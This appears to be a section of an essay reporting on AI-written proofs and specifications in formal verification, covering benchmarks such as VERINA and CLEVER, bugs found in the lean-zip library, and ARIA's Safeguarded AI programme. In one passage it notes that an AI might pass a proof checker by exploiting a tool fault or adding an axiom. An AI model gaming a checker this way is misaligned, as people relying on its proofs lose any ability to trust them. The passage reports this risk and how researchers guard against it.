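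Asking the user a well-chosen question can make review easier. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2] or [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40 per cent without it. TiCoder asks only about cases where the candidates differ, so it would miss a mistake common to all of them.

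These methods have found mistakes in real verified systems. *IronSpec*, a framework that combines automatic sanity checks with proofs about what a specification should imply, helped its developers find ten specification bugs in six such systems, with at least one in each.

### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because when a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. He expects that as proofs become automatic, the difficulty will move to defining the specification.

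*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested how well language models could write programs with proofs when given a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. On a narrower task, pure verification in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

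Lean has since caught up. Ganguly and colleagues built EasyProver, which uses an ordinary commercial model, Anthropic's Fable 5, without further training. The model splits a proof into parts and gives them to copies of itself, each with its own workspace, while Lean checks their attempts. The hardest proofs required more than 300 copies. The table compares EasyProver's results on four sets of verification tasks with the best results that earlier studies reported for general-purpose language models.

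| Benchmark | General-purpose models, earlier | EasyProver, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 tasks) | 19.6% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri (77) | 18.2% | 100% |
| NTP4VC (600) | 1.7% | 99.5% |
| CLEVER (161) | 23.6% | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that ran |

EasyProver's figures also include refutations, which are proofs that the statement in the task is false. On NTP4VC, it produced 588 proofs and nine refutations. An earlier system, from the company Harmonic, proved 160 of VERINA's 189 statements and refuted another 23. Each refutation shows that a program and its specification don't match, so a prover that can refute statements is also a validation tool.

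EasyProver still fails on harder material. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI write thousands of new specifications for the translated Rust programs. Proofs of these specifications must deal with numbers that overflow and lists that run out. EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes allowed for each. The AI could see the programs when it wrote the specifications, so even a successful proof may show only that a program does what it appears to do.

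Results also depend heavily on the tools a model is given. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 up to 50 attempts at each proof, with Lean's error messages but little other help. The models wrote and proved correct programs for 15 and 19 per cent of VERINA's tasks, and each completed one of the 153 tasks in another benchmark, VeriBench. With better tools, Opus 4.6 did far better on CLEVER's tasks, although those may be easier.

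### Specifications written by AI

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Lahiri proposes scoring the resulting specification on soundness and completeness. It is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Developers can estimate both from tests before anyone has written a program. In the common-elements example, GPT-4's specification accepts the right answer, [2, 3]. But it also accepts the answer when a tester changes it to [2], so it is incomplete.

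Specifications are often incomplete. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) cites a study of specifications that GPT-5 wrote for simple Python functions. Of those that accepted the correct program, only 39.5 per cent also rejected every altered version of it.

A stricter method compares the generated specification with a reference that a person has written. CLEVER accepts a specification P only if somebody proves it equivalent to the reference Q:

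for every program f: (for all x, P(f, x)) ↔ (for all x, Q(f, x))

*CLEVER* (2025) accepts a generated specification only if exactly the same programs satisfy it and the reference specification. When the benchmark appeared, the best system produced an accepted specification for three of the 161 tasks. *VERINA* (2025) instead checks soundness and completeness against its reference separately. It first uses language models to attempt proofs, then relies on tests when the models can't settle the question, as models of the time often couldn't.

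*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer AI systems on CLEVER. The strongest, based on Claude Opus 4.6, produced accepted specifications for 67 tasks over several runs, but it judged that it had written reasonable ones for 159. The researchers inspected its work and found that the benchmark accounted for most of the difference.

They found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 of the 80, the writer had put "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was needed. For example, the specification for a function that returns the largest element of a list might read "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. In 21 cases, the writer had misinterpreted the plain-language description.

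Another 13 tasks had a sound reference but a description that allowed other readings. Lahiri's example of such a description is "remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], some users would want [1, 2, 3, 4] and others [1, 3, 4]. A specification can therefore express what a user meant and still not match the reference, because the reference's author read the description differently. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of 105 tasks. Only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the reference.

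A specification can also agree with the reference and still be wrong. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are equivalent under CLEVER's formula, since every program fails both. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. A generated specification that matches a flawed reference may also contain the same mistake. Only the user can say whether the meaning shared by the two specifications is what she wants.

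*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* proposes a check that needs no reference. A model translates the request into two different formal languages, and the user accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The paper warns that voting among several attempts in one language can reinforce a common mistake. Using two languages should make the mistakes less alike, but both versions could still give "remove duplicates" a meaning the user didn't intend.

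### Bugs in AI-written programs with proofs

Early in 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the library compresses anything. But according to de Moura, Lean's chief architect, the library also passed zlib's test suite, and other proofs cover parts of the compression method.

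The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack the library without telling it about the proofs. In more than 105 million automated tests, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found the two bugs that Bowne and Spindler mention, both outside the verified part. One was in the code that reads zip archives. A tiny file could be labeled as containing exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

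The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit size wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. Reading a file into that space can then overwrite other data. By the earlier repair rule, both bugs were in the unproved surroundings, because developers could fix them without changing the proofs.

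Other failures came from wrong specifications. The Claude system still proved 34 programs correct against CLEVER's flawed reference specifications, the GPT-5.4 system 33 and the Kimi K2.5 system 24. Each proof was valid, but the program may do something nobody asked for. Such proofs were more common when the mistake had weakened the specification. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed references, so a team that waits for proofs to fail will miss many specification errors.

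The proof tools can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For certain enormous positions, its logical definition gave an empty text but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results give a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's core proof checker was sound. The trick works only if a proof relies on compiled code, which a user can detect by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms.

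An AI under pressure to produce a proof might exploit such a fault. *FVSpec* (2026), another set of Lean tasks, warns that an AI can pass the checker by "changing the question", for instance by adding an axiom. Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by setting the statement to be proved in advance and allowing only listed axioms.

### Did AI help come too late?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI expected AI to help find proofs, but not to help much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, and perhaps not even then.

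AI can now help with proofs. Omohundro, replying to the critics, reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. This forecast has held up well. Besides the results on program verification, Trail of Bits reports that Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. It is uncertain whether proofs about large, messy systems will become as routine, given EasyProver's failures on the translated Rust programs.

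AI has also begun to help with specifications. AI systems write mostly reasonable specifications for small functions, and they found errors that people had missed in half of CLEVER's human-written reference specifications. People can benefit from this help without trusting the AI. For example, if it claims that the empty list satisfies a specification, anyone can check that in a few seconds.

These results are much weaker evidence about the threats the critics had in mind. CLEVER could confirm 80 errors because each task was a short function with a description in ordinary language. Nobody has a comparable description of every way a DNA sequence can harm people. An AI might suggest that a model of disease omits some mechanism, but biologists would need experiments to check whether it was right. The critics expected the progress on proofs. Their doubts about specification look too pessimistic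 for small programs, but their prediction is still untested for world models of the gravest dangers.

### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put GS AI into practice, has changed direction partly because general-purpose AI improved so fast. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started the £59 million programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the GS AI paper.

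The original plan had three parts. Researchers would develop languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use them. Other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper" AI, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as a basis for products in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

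On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no team. ARIA decided to build a broader set of tools instead. Dalrymple suggested that a first demonstration could be a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

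ARIA later cancelled its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical machinery, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. The programme's current web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the original plan's hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

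The second programme thesis, published in May 2026, adds a political reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She doesn't say that world models proved too hard to build. But the new focus moves the programme towards digital systems, which engineers can describe more completely than a human body or an economy.

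Ammann treats validation as central. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One strand of the programme therefore develops tools to help people examine both by revealing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would help people state requirements that they know only tacitly or that are spread across several groups. A monitor would check during operation whether observations still fit the mathematical model. A separate strand deals with who decides what risk is acceptable, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

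ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The thesis cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack, and its plan relies on AI to reduce the labour that kept such work small. Energy, transport and medical devices are goals for when the tools mature. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and she leaves open whether progress will justify another round of application funding before then.
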